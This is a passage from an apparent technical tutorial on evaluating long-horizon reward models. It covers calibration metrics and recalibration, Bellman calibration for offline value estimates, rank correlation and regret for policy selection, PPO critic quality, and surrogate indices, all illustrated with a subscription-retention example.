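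Wide bins have the opposite fault, since overestimates and underestimates inside a bin cancel. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can hide calibration error but never add to it, leaving sampling noise aside. For one image classifier, 15 bins suggested an error of about 0.02, and finer bins revealed at least twice as much. They recommend a corrected estimate, which *V-ECE* (2026) writes as

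$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left[\left(\bar f_b - \bar y_b\right)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b - 1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates how much of each squared gap is due to chance. In the example, it lowers the total from 0.0090 to 0.0083, so chance explains little of the error.

Errors can also cancel between different actions. In 250 of the 500 trajectories at 0.3, the assistant might have offered a call with a human, and 50% of those might have ended in renewal. In the other 250, it might have sent a link to the help pages, with 14% ending in renewal. The diagram would show a gap of only 0.02, yet the model would give both actions the same reward. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a "grouping diagram" that can expose this problem by splitting each bin into two sets whose outcomes differ as much as possible.

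A long-horizon reward model also makes many predictions about each trajectory. If it is too confident in January and not confident enough in October, pooling the months can make it look calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore requires the model to be calibrated at each checkpoint of a trajectory separately. Pooling also exaggerates the amount of evidence, because 1,000 customers with 100 replies each supply 100,000 predictions but only 1,000 outcomes.

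### Why a calibrated model can be useless

In the example, 465 of the 1,000 customers stayed, so a model that predicted 0.465 for everyone would have an ECE of zero despite being useless as a reward.

The Brier score, or mean squared error, does penalise such a model. When all the cases in a group share one prediction $f_b$, the score splits exactly into two parts, as *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) sets out:

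$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(f_i - y_i)^2 = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(f_b - \bar y_b)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Refinement error is small when the model sorts cases into groups in which the outcome almost never or almost always occurs. It doesn't depend on the probabilities the model assigns to those groups.

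| Predictor | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.234 |
| 0.465 for everyone | 0 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| The model, with each group corrected to its realised rate | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The model has a lower Brier score than the constant prediction despite being worse calibrated, so a lower score doesn't prove better calibration. Its advantage comes from the differences between the groups' realised rates. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives refinement error as the constant predictor's error minus the variance of those rates, here 0.249 − 0.024. Miscalibration accounts for less than 4% of the model's score, so a company that watched only the Brier score could easily overlook the problem in the top group.

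Squared error on numerical returns splits in the same way. Gneiting and Resin give an ecology example in which a baseline model and a regression both made calibrated predictions of butterfly populations, but the regression was much better at telling large populations from small ones.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, interpret the two terms more practically. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best correction of the model's outputs would remove, and refinement error is the part that would remain. A developer can estimate both by fitting a correction and measuring how far the loss falls. This also works for cross-entropy. They also found that the two errors reach their lowest points at different stages of training, so they recommend stopping when refinement error is lowest and fixing calibration afterwards.

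### Correcting the predictions

Recalibration passes the model's output through a fitted curve and leaves the model itself alone. Three kinds of curve are common.

*Sigmoid fitting*, or Platt scaling, uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, $A$ and $B$. For a raw score $z$, the corrected probability is

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(Az+B)}$$

In the example, $z$ is the log-odds of the prediction, $\log(f/(1-f))$. The best fit changes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to about 0.73, 0.50 and 0.34. The gap for the top group shrinks from 0.20 to 0.03, but the prediction for the middle group is now 0.05 too low, because two fitted numbers can't match three groups exactly.

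*Histogram binning* replaces each prediction with the realised rate in its bin, here 0.70, 0.55 and 0.32. It can follow a curve of any shape, but each bin needs enough data of its own. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of cases required for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of bins. As a compromise, they fit a smooth curve first and then average its values within each bin.

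*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Its algorithm goes through the cases in order of prediction and merges neighbouring groups whenever the group with higher predictions has the lower average outcome. The three groups' average outcomes already rise with their predictions, so the result matches histogram binning. If only 100 of the top 200 customers had stayed, their rate of 0.50 would be below the middle group's 0.55. The algorithm would then merge the two groups and give both the rate of 265 out of 500, or 0.53. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses the same procedure to draw reliability diagrams without hand-picked bins.

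*Probability calibration*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, recommends isotonic regression for samples of more than about 1,000 cases and finds the sigmoid most effective for small ones. With either method, the developer should fit the curve on data not used to train the model. The developer should then test the corrected model on a third dataset, because *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that isotonic regression always has zero calibration error on the data used to fit it.

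A strictly increasing correction $g$, such as a sigmoid with negative $A$, leaves the ranking unchanged, so if $f(a) > f(b)$, then $g(f(a)) > g(f(b))$. Such a correction makes no difference when a system only picks the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. Isotonic regression, however, can create ties, and histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins.

Correcting the scores can change which behaviour training favours, because the policy maximises an average of predictions. Suppose a bold style of reply scores 0.9 in 55% of conversations and 0.3 in the rest, while a cautious style always scores 0.6. The uncorrected reward favours the bold style, by 0.63 to 0.60. When the realised rates replace the scores, the cautious style is better, by 0.55 to 0.53.

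### How recalibration fared on reward models for reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution, and developers often read the score as the probability that the final answer will be correct. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this reading in *Know What You Don't Know*. They had language models complete partial solutions to mathematics problems many times and compared the success rates with the scores. The reward models were usually too optimistic, especially for weak solvers and hard problems. On AIME competition problems, with one 7-billion-parameter solver, a leading reward model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51, and overestimates made up 97% of its squared error.

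Park and colleagues then tried to correct the scores using easier problems. A one-parameter rescaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression all helped when the errors ran in one direction, but they typically failed on AIME. Each method applies the same correction to every case with the same score, regardless of the problem's difficulty. They did better by retraining the reward model's last layer, which lets the correction vary with the problem and the position in the solution. ECE for the same solver fell to 0.07.

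Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The weakest solver got only 0.4% of AIME attempts right, so a model could match the corrected ECE of 0.004 by always predicting almost zero. The corrected error was 0.13 when every bin was weighted equally.

The corrected scores were still useful. Park and colleagues used them to decide how many attempts, up to 64, a small solver should make at each problem in an easier set. The uncorrected scores were so optimistic that the solver made about one attempt per problem and got 23% right. With the corrected scores, it averaged 41 attempts and got 46% right, close to the 48% it reached with all 64.

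*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) improved calibration further with a different method, but only for reward models that already ranked solutions reliably.

### Checking values when nobody has seen the full return

All these checks require realised returns, which are sometimes unavailable. After a price rise in the spring, for example, no customer has yet completed a year at the new price. Or the company may want to know the value of customers under a new assistant that has not served anyone. The company still has records of single steps, which show a customer's situation, what the assistant did, what the customer paid that month and the customer's situation a month later.

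For this case, van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker test. Let $\pi$ be the *target policy*, the one whose value the company wants to know. A value prediction $v$ is *Bellman calibrated* if

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R + \gamma v(S') \mid v(S)\,\right]$$

where $S$ is the current situation, $R$ the next reward and $S'$ the next situation. The expression $R + \gamma v(S')$ is the temporal-difference target. For the true value function, the Bellman equation says that the expected target equals the value in every single situation. Bellman calibration asks only that they agree on average among situations with the same prediction. The company can check this by comparing two numbers in each bin, without modelling what follows from every possible transcript.

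Suppose the company measures revenue in monthly fees and discounts it by a factor of $\gamma = 0.95 per month$. Customers with a predicted value of 12 fees pay an average of 0.9 fees in the next month, and the average prediction for them a month later is 11.4. The target is $0.9 + 0.95 \times 11.4 = 11.73$, so the original prediction is 0.27 fees too high by this test.

The overall measure is the *Bellman calibration error*, the root mean square of these gaps over the situations in the data, whose distribution is $\rho$:

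$$\text{Cal}(v)^2 = \mathbb{E}_\rho\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R + \gamma v(S') - v(S) \mid v(S)\,\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Averaging within groups before squaring largely cancels the randomness of single months. That randomness remains in the temporal-difference loss, which squares before averaging.

### From one-step gaps to errors in value

A gap of 0.27 fees between prediction and target may come from a much larger error. If the model overrates every customer by 5.4 fees, the prediction is 5.4 too high and the target is $0.95 \times 5.4 = 5.13$ too high, so the gap is only 0.27. In general, a constant error of $c$ produces a gap of $(1-\gamma)c$.

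The paper's main bound contains the same factor. If $\hat v$ is the model's prediction and $v_0$ the true value, then

$$\|\hat v - v_0\| \le \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\left\{\text{Cal}(\hat v) + \min_{\theta}\|\theta(\hat v) - v_0\|\right\}$$

The double bars denote root-mean-square size over the situations in the data. The second term in the braces is the refinement error, which is what remains after the best possible correction $\theta$ that uses only the model's prediction. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20 when $\gamma$ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. $C$ measures coverage. It equals 1 if the mix of situations stays the same under the target policy, and grows if that policy shifts the mix towards situations that are rare in the data.

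### Using the old assistant's records for the new one

The test needs the average target under the new assistant, but the records show what the old one did. van der Laan and Kallus bridge the gap with a *doubly robust* target, which combines two imperfect estimates:

$$\hat Y = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S)\,\hat q(S,a) + \hat w\left\{R + \gamma v(S') - \hat q(S,A)\right\}$$

Here $\hat q(S,a)$ is a model's estimate of the one-step target after action $a$, and $\hat w$ is an estimate of how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to take the recorded action $A$.

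In the earlier double-charge example, suppose the old assistant arranged a refund 20% of the time and otherwise sent a link, and the new one arranges a refund 80% of the time. The true targets are 0.78 after a refund and 0.61 after a link, so the new assistant's true average is $0.8 \times 0.78 + 0.2 \times 0.61 = 0.746$. Suppose $\hat q$ wrongly gives 0.75 and 0.60, which makes the sum in the formula 0.72. Refunds have a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$ and links a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$, so the correction averages $0.2 \times 4 \times 0.03 + 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 0.01 = 0.026$. Adding it to 0.72 gives the true average of 0.746.

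Correct weights thus make up for a wrong $\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is right, the correction averages to zero whatever the weights are. If both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so when both errors are small, the bias is much smaller than either.

### Iterated Bellman Calibration

The same targets can also correct the model. The procedure needs a set of recorded steps that played no part in training it.

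1. Freeze the original model $\hat v$ and start with $V_0 = \hat v$.
2. For every recorded step, compute the doubly robust target, using the current $V_k$ for the value of the next situation.
3. Fit a curve $g$ that predicts these targets from the original prediction $\hat v(S)$ alone.
4. Set $V_{k+1} = g(\hat v)$ and return to step 2, because the new values have changed the targets.

The rounds must be repeated because each one removes only part of the error. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a constant error shrinks by 5% per round and takes 90 rounds to fall below 1% of its original size. Each round takes little compute because the curve has only one input.

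To fit the curve, van der Laan and Kallus consider histogram binning and isotonic regression. For histogram binning, their theory suggests using about the cube root of the number of steps, or about ten bins for 1,000 steps. Isotonic regression chooses its own bins, but these can change from round to round, and if they do, the guarantee on value error no longer holds. They recommend a hybrid that uses isotonic regression to choose the bins once, then histogram binning on those same bins.

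The corrections were tested in simulations where the original predictions were informative but had the wrong scale. The table gives the errors after correction as a fraction of the errors before, over 100 repetitions.

| Flaw in the original predictions | Correction | Squared error in value | Bellman calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by a linear formula | Straight line | 0.75 | 0.63 |
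| Training stopped after four rounds | Straight line | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Rewards changed after training | Straight line | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Distorted along a curve | Straight line | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Distorted along a curve | Isotonic | 0.92 | 0.54 |

The third row resembles the company's price rise. The model trained on 2,000 examples from before the change, and 100 recent examples were enough for a useful correction. But the simulation changed only the rewards, all by the same linear formula, which suits this kind of correction. A real price rise may drive away students but not businesses, and a single correction curve could not fix the predictions for both. In the last row, the correction nearly halved the calibration error but cut the squared value error by only 8%, so most of the value error did not come from miscalibration.

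A harder test used recorded data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with eleven target policies. The hybrid method lowered Bellman calibration error by 21% to 23%, depending on the estimator. The squared one-step error stayed the same, and the error in the estimated return of each policy fell by only about 2%. Straight-line and purely isotonic corrections sometimes made the Bellman measures worse. The corrections helped much more when the original model was deliberately undertrained. Neither set of experiments included training a policy on the corrected values.

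### What a Bellman-calibrated model can still get wrong

The true value function always passes the test, so a model that clearly fails it is wrong. Passing is only weak evidence that a model is right, because errors in different situations can average out within a group. For example, if customers pay 0.9 fees a month on average and $\gamma$ is 0.95, a model that predicts 18 for everyone is perfectly Bellman calibrated, since $0.9 + 0.95 \times 18 = 18$.

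The test is also weak when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose the model gives a group of customers a 0.9 chance of renewal in every month of the year, and 70% of them renew. Without discounting, each of the first eleven predictions equals the next, and only the last step shows the gap of 0.20. Averaged over twelve steps, the gap is 0.017. For customers who joined after the price rise, the last step has not happened yet, so the test would find no error. The test works better on monthly revenue than on renewal at 12 months, because every payment provides new evidence.

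Coverage is a particular problem for assistants that write free text. The weight $\hat w$ for a reply is the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old models, and small differences per token multiply over the whole reply. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% higher, the weight is about 17,000, and a few such replies can dominate the estimate. Van der Laan and Kallus suggest calibrating action values where coverage is poor, as they did for Hopper. This avoids the weights, but it checks the predictions only for the kinds of action in the records.

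Their follow-up, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), applies a similar correction to weights that reflect how often a new policy reaches each situation and action. These weights avoid multiplying ratios across the steps of a trajectory, but they also become unstable where the old policy's data has few examples.

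## What does rank correlation with real outcomes show, and what does it miss?

A policy in training learns from differences between scores, so a reward model has to give higher scores to the behaviour that turns out better. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. The model that predicted 0.465 for every customer was perfectly calibrated but didn't rank them. Developers therefore also compare the order of a model's predictions with the order of the actual outcomes.

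### Measuring agreement between two orderings

Suppose the subscription company has tried ten versions of its assistant. The best version kept 75% of its customers, the next 74%, and so on down to 66%. A reward model scores the same ten versions, ranking the sixth-best first and the other nine in the correct order.

*Spearman's correlation* replaces each value with its rank and correlates the two sets of ranks. For $n$ items without ties, it is

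$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s two ranks. The sixth-best version is five places too high, and each of the five better versions is one place too low. The squared differences add up to 30, so $\rho = 1 - 180/990 = 0.82$.

*Kendall's correlation* instead takes the share of pairs ordered correctly and subtracts the share ordered wrongly. The model orders 40 of the 45 pairs correctly and 5 wrongly, so $\tau = (40-5)/45 = 0.78$. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of pairs ordered correctly, here 89%.

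All three numbers look good, but the company wants to launch one version, and the model recommends one that keeps 70% of customers. A version picked at random would keep 70.5% on average. *Regret@k* detects this failure. It is the value of the best policy minus the value of the best policy among the model's top $k$:

$$\text{regret@}k = \max_{i} V_i \;-\; \max_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} V_i$$

Regret@1 is 0.05 in the example, but regret@2 is zero because the model ranks the true best version second. A company that could try the model's top two versions on real customers would lose nothing. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, which makes it comparable across tasks. On that scale, the example's regret@1 is 0.56. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) also suggests measures for safety-critical settings that account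 for a policy's worst returns as well as its average.

Ten policies are also weak evidence. An approximate 95% interval for the correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

which runs from 0.39 to 0.96. With 100 policies and the same correlation, it would run from 0.74 to 0.87. The formula treats the policies as independent draws, so ten checkpoints from a single training run would tell the company even less.

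For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure is *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P\left(f(X_{\text{success}}) > f(X_{\text{failure}})\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\left(f(X_{\text{success}}) = f(X_{\text{failure}})\right)$$

A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect separation has an AUC of 1.

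### A perfect model can have a low correlation

Suppose a model knows every customer's true chance of staying, $p$. These chances average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome $Y$ is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The covariance between $p$ and $Y$ equals the variance of $p$, so the ordinary correlation between them is

$$\text{corr}(p, Y) = \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{sd}(p)\,\text{sd}(Y)} = \frac{\text{sd}(p)}{\text{sd}(Y)} = \frac{0.2}{0.5} = 0.40$$

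No model can do better on these customers, because the rest of the variation is luck. Rank measures have similar limits. If half the customers have a chance of 0.3 and the other half have a chance of 0.7, the perfect model's Spearman correlation is also 0.40, and its AUC is 0.70. A correlation of 0.36 could therefore come from an excellent model of noisy outcomes or a mediocre model of predictable ones.

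Averaging several outcomes raises the limit. If a coding agent restarts sixteen times from the same point, a perfect model correlates at 0.87 with the share of successes. When whole policies are compared, each average covers many customers, but the true averages also lie closer together, which lowers the limit. If assistants' true retention rates average 70% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and each assistant has served 1,000 customers, the limit is about 0.81.

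The company can't rerun a customer's year, so it doesn't know how much customers' true chances vary or how high a rank correlation any reward model could reach. It can still compare two reward models on the same customers, since luck lowers the correlation for both.

### Easy tasks and good attempts

A reward model's scores can rank trajectories from different tasks, several attempts at one task, or whole policies. A model that ranks one of these well may still rank the others poorly.

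Suppose half of a coding agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate. A reward model that predicts 0.9 for every attempt at an easy task and 0.1 for every attempt at a hard one is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC over all attempts is 0.90. Among attempts at any one task, though, every score is tied, so the AUC is 0.5. The model would be useless as a reward because nothing the agent did would change its score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) makes this point about confidence scores, with an example in which every answer to an easy question gets 0.95 and every answer to a hard one gets 0.05. It proposes measuring discrimination within each question.

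Real scores show a milder form of the problem. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal state to estimate whether its answer is correct. Among answers to the same question, the probe's AUC was 0.650 for one language model and 0.637 for another. These figures were 0.07 to 0.24 below the overall AUC, depending on the dataset. Picking the answer with the highest score worked about as well as a majority vote, although the samples often included a correct answer.

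*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) likewise found that, on average, measures of a model's certainty ranked questions better than they ranked answers to the same question, for every model and dataset. The choice of questions explains part of this gap. The within-question measure compares right answers with wrong ones, so it leaves out the easiest and hardest questions, whose answers are all right or all wrong. On a matched set of questions, the gap disappeared for one model on two datasets.

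The subscription company's task is harder because it can observe only one outcome for each customer's year. If long-standing customers mostly stay and new ones mostly leave whatever the assistant writes, a model could get a high AUC from account age alone. The company could compare customers with similar accounts who received different replies, but if last year's assistant offered refunds mainly to the angriest customers, refunds would look harmful. Random assignment, which the *Globe* researchers used for discounts, removes this bias.

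Ranking whole policies is easier in one respect, because random errors average out. If the predictions for single customers are wrong by about 0.2 in either direction, the average over 1,000 customers is wrong by only about 0.006. A consistent bias toward one policy's style doesn't average out. Suppose the reward model overrates long replies by 0.06, and only the sixth-best assistant writes them. That assistant's predicted retention rises from 0.70 to 0.76, just above the best assistant's 0.75. This alone would produce the faulty ranking in the first example, even if the model ranked each assistant's own conversations perfectly.

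### How well value estimates have ranked policies

Robotics researchers have studied policy ranking for years because trying a bad policy on a real robot is costly. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) used only recorded data to train 256 policies for each of several simulated control tasks. They ranked the policies by predicted value at the start of an episode, then ran each one for 100 episodes to find its actual value.

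The value functions learned during training overrated nearly every policy. One algorithm, D4PG, trained policies to maximize predicted value without keeping them close to the recorded actions. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, its policies had the highest predicted values but the worst results. Paine and colleagues then froze each policy and trained a new value function for it on the same data, a method called *fitted Q-evaluation*. For the two algorithms that kept policies close to the recorded actions, rank correlation with this method was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often near zero. Rank correlation was still low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Ranking policies by temporal-difference error worked poorly.

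Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, varied how well the data suited the policies. In the favourable setting, the data covered a wide range of behaviour and the policies had learned from it. In the harder setting, the data came from sources such as random exploration and human demonstrations, and most of the policies had not learned from it. They reported a rank correlation of 0.69 in the favourable setting and 0.25 in the harder one. The tasks differed too, so the match between data and policies may not explain the whole drop. No method came close to a perfect ranking in either setting.

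The best method also depended on the measure. In the harder setting, a version of fitted Q-evaluation had the lowest regret@1, but importance sampling, which reweights old data to resemble data from the new policy, had a higher rank correlation. Regret matters more to a developer who will launch only the top policy.

Both studies used simulators, so the researchers could run even terrible policies to learn their true order. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead constructs policies whose order is known and uses them to test a reward model. The method starts from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, and then has four steps.

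1. Estimate the action values of the expert policy that is assumed to have produced the preferred trajectories.
2. Train a first policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Move this policy towards the expert in stages. With exact estimates, each stage provably has a higher true value than the one before.
4. Run the policy from each stage, add up the rewards that the candidate model gives it, and compute Spearman's correlation between this ranking and the known one.

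They tested the method on five rewards of known quality, in a grid world and on a simulated running robot.

| Candidate reward | Score in the grid world | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward, rewritten without changing the best policy | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for an unrelated goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid world) or random (robot) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

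An earlier method that compares only two groups of trajectories gave the first four rewards the same perfect score, so the longer chain of policies reveals more. The last row is odd because an uninformative reward should score about zero on average. The explanation may be that better policies in the grid world finish sooner and so collect a constant reward for fewer steps. The results show that scores fall as the flaws grow, but not that policies trained on high-scoring rewards do better, which would be stronger evidence. The method also assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy. The subscription company's best past conversations probably don't meet that standard, and a high score would be evidence for the reward only on behaviour like that in the trajectories supplied.

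### Ranking the next step

Sampling several continuations from the same point can supply training targets. For language models that reason in text, it also allows a finer test of ranking. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used this method to examine the *critic*, the value function that the standard algorithm PPO trains alongside the policy. They estimated the true value after each step from 256 continuations, using a 7-billion-parameter policy that solved competition mathematics problems.

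By the usual measure, the critics were good. *Explained variance* compares a critic's squared errors with those of a constant prediction:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (v_i - \hat v_i)^2}{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the true value, $\hat v_i$ is the prediction and $\bar v$ is the average true value. A perfect critic scores 1, and these scored 0.7 to 0.9. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point, for most of training the critic picked the best one about as often as chance. Both results can hold because most steps barely change the probability of success. A critic can therefore explain much of the variance by identifying which problems are easy and which solutions are already going wrong.

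The five steps differed enough to rank, since estimates from just nine fresh continuations identified the best one much more often than the critic did, even though each estimate had a standard deviation of up to 0.17. When Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic with such estimates, the 7-billion-parameter model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the training steps and two-thirds of the training time. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent for long command-line tasks, still reports explained variance, with values of 0.71 to 0.86 for a critic that began training before the policy did. Those values are weak evidence of whether the critic can rank the agent's next actions.

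Critics trained for a fixed policy can still do little better than chance at predicting whether value rises or falls, so learning from a fixed policy may not be enough to make a long-horizon reward model accurate. It might be expected to help, since a critic otherwise has to keep up with a changing policy. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, describes a method called VC-PPO that first trains the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy, for this kind of reason. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained critics for a fixed policy and checked whether each predicted rise or fall between two points in a solution matched the direction found by repeated continuations. Standard critics were right 50.5% of the time with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy. Both figures rose only to about 51% when the test was restricted to changes that stood out from sampling noise.

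Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this problem *value flattening*. As training went on, their critic got better at separating successful solutions from failed ones, as measured by AUC, but its predictions varied less within each solution. They trace part of the problem to the Monte Carlo target, which is the same at every step. For predictions $V_1, \dots, V_n$ with average $\bar V$ and a final outcome $G$, the squared-error loss splits into two parts:

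$$L_{\text{MC}} = \underbrace{(G - \bar V)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(V_t - \bar V)^2}_{\text{variation between steps}}$$

The last term penalises any variation between steps. In the earlier three-step example, the predictions 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 before a success have a loss of 0.150. Predicting their average, 0.633, at every step would lower it to 0.134. The true values would still have the lowest average loss given unlimited data, but when data is limited, predicting the same value at every step is an easy way to reduce the loss.

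Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three well-spaced points in most solutions, with a fourth near the end of long ones. Average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. With three randomly placed points, the smaller policy scored 36.6%, slightly less than with ordinary PPO. Random points weaken the flattening penalty just as much, so the penalty can't be the main reason for the gain. The paper's other explanation is that neighbouring positions share almost all their text and produce nearly identical updates.

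*TPPO* changes the critic's design instead. The critic gives each token a number, adds these up to get the log-odds of success, and converts the total to a probability. This raised its accuracy on the direction of changes to 52.7%, or 53.9% for the clearer changes. At two model sizes, policies trained with this critic scored on average 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than policies trained with standard PPO. A gain of two or three points in directional accuracy seems too small to account for all of the improvement in scores.

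Critics can help training even when they rank steps badly. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with GRPO, which has no critic, in more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few trajectories, and GRPO caught up in many settings as the number grew. For agents working on long command-line tasks, PPO still did better with 512 trajectories per update and matched GRPO with 2,048, though each of these settings had only one training run. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as reference answers in the mathematics experiments.

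In its simplest form, PPO subtracts the value model's prediction from the actual outcome, so a success counts for less on an easy problem than on a hard one. A prediction that reflects only the problem's difficulty is enough to remove much of the noise, and the outcome still shows whether the attempt worked. But training on a long-horizon reward model uses its prediction in place of the outcome, so if the model doesn't score good replies above bad ones to the same customer, the policy has nothing useful to learn from it.

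## Can accurate predictions of long-run outcomes still mislead a policy?

A reward model can predict very well which customers will stay and still be wrong about what would make them stay. People who watch a lot on a streaming service tend to renew, so hours watched predict renewal well. But Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, point out that free time raises both how much people watch and how likely they are to keep paying. Part of the link between hours and renewal is therefore not caused by watching.

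Suppose half of the customers have plenty of free time, watch ten hours a week and renew 90% of the time, while the other half watch two hours and renew 50% of the time. A straight-line model fitted to these customers predicts both rates exactly, and its predicted renewal rate rises five percentage points with each extra weekly hour. The service then starts playing the next episode automatically, and everyone watches one more hour a week. The model predicts a five-point rise in renewal. If free time was the only reason heavy viewers renewed more often, renewal will not change.

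No test on held-out customers would expose this error, because those customers chose their hours for the same reasons as the rest. The model estimates how likely a customer is to renew, given what has happened so far. A policy needs the difference that an action makes:

$$\tau_{aa'}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(a) - Y(a') \mid X = x\,\right]$$

Here $Y(a)$ is the outcome that a customer with characteristics $x$ would have after action $a$, and $Y(a')$ is the outcome after the alternative. Each customer gets only one of the two actions, so nobody observes this difference for any one customer.

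Marketers face the same problem when they try to keep customers from leaving. Yang and colleagues note that a discount will not necessarily keep a subscriber who is at high risk of leaving. They cite a telecommunications company whose retention efforts made more customers leave, perhaps because its recommendations drew attention to their past usage and made switching plans seem easier.

### The surrogate index and its assumptions

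Measuring a 12-month effect in an experiment takes 12 months. A *surrogate* is an early measurement, such as the number of articles a subscriber reads in the first six months, that stands in for a later outcome. A *surrogate index* combines several surrogates into one prediction of the later outcome. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed it in 2019 to estimate long-term effects early.

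The method needs two datasets. Historical records, $H$, contain customers' characteristics $X$, their surrogates $S$ and their long-term outcomes $Y$. An experiment, $E$, contains $X$, $S$ and the action $A$ that each customer received, but the long-term outcomes have not arrived yet. The index is the average historical outcome among customers with the same characteristics and surrogates:

$$\tilde Y = \mathbb{E}_H\left[\,Y \mid S, X\,\right]$$

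The analyst computes the index for everyone in the experiment and compares its average across actions. A long-horizon reward model that scores the first months of a customer's trajectory works much like the index, but it takes a transcript as input instead of a few measurements.

The comparison gives the true long-term effect under three assumptions. A proper experiment guarantees one of them, *randomised treatment*, which means that among customers with the same characteristics, chance decides which action each one gets, and every action has some chance of being chosen.

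*Surrogacy* means that once we know a customer's characteristics and surrogates, also knowing the action wouldn't help us predict the long-term outcome. If a discount teaches subscribers to threaten to cancel every year, and they first do so in month 11, surrogates measured over the first six months won't reflect it.

*Comparability* means that the same characteristics and surrogates predict the same long-term outcome in both datasets. Yang and colleagues give the example of a news section that only very loyal subscribers normally read. If an action persuades less loyal subscribers to read it too, reading the section no longer indicates the same loyalty.

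Together, these assumptions let the index replace the missing outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}_E[Y \mid A, X] = \mathbb{E}_E\big[\,\mathbb{E}_E[Y \mid S, X, A] \,\big|\, A, X\big] = \mathbb{E}_E\big[\,\mathbb{E}_E[Y \mid S, X] \,\big|\, A, X\big] = \mathbb{E}_E[\tilde Y \mid A, X]$$

The first step always holds. The second uses surrogacy to drop $A$, and the third uses comparability to replace the experimental average with the historical one. Because actions are randomised, we can then read differences between them as effects. Yang and colleagues prove that any policy has the same value on the index as on the true outcome, so the best policy is also the same.

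Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. Adding more surrogates makes it more plausible that they capture everything an action does, but Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, show that surrogacy can fail even when they do. Suppose two customers both watch six hours a week, but only the first has automatic playback. Some of the first customer's hours came from automatic playback, so that customer probably has less free time than the second. If free time also affects renewal, knowing which customer had automatic playback still helps predict renewal, even if automatic playback affects renewal only through hours watched.

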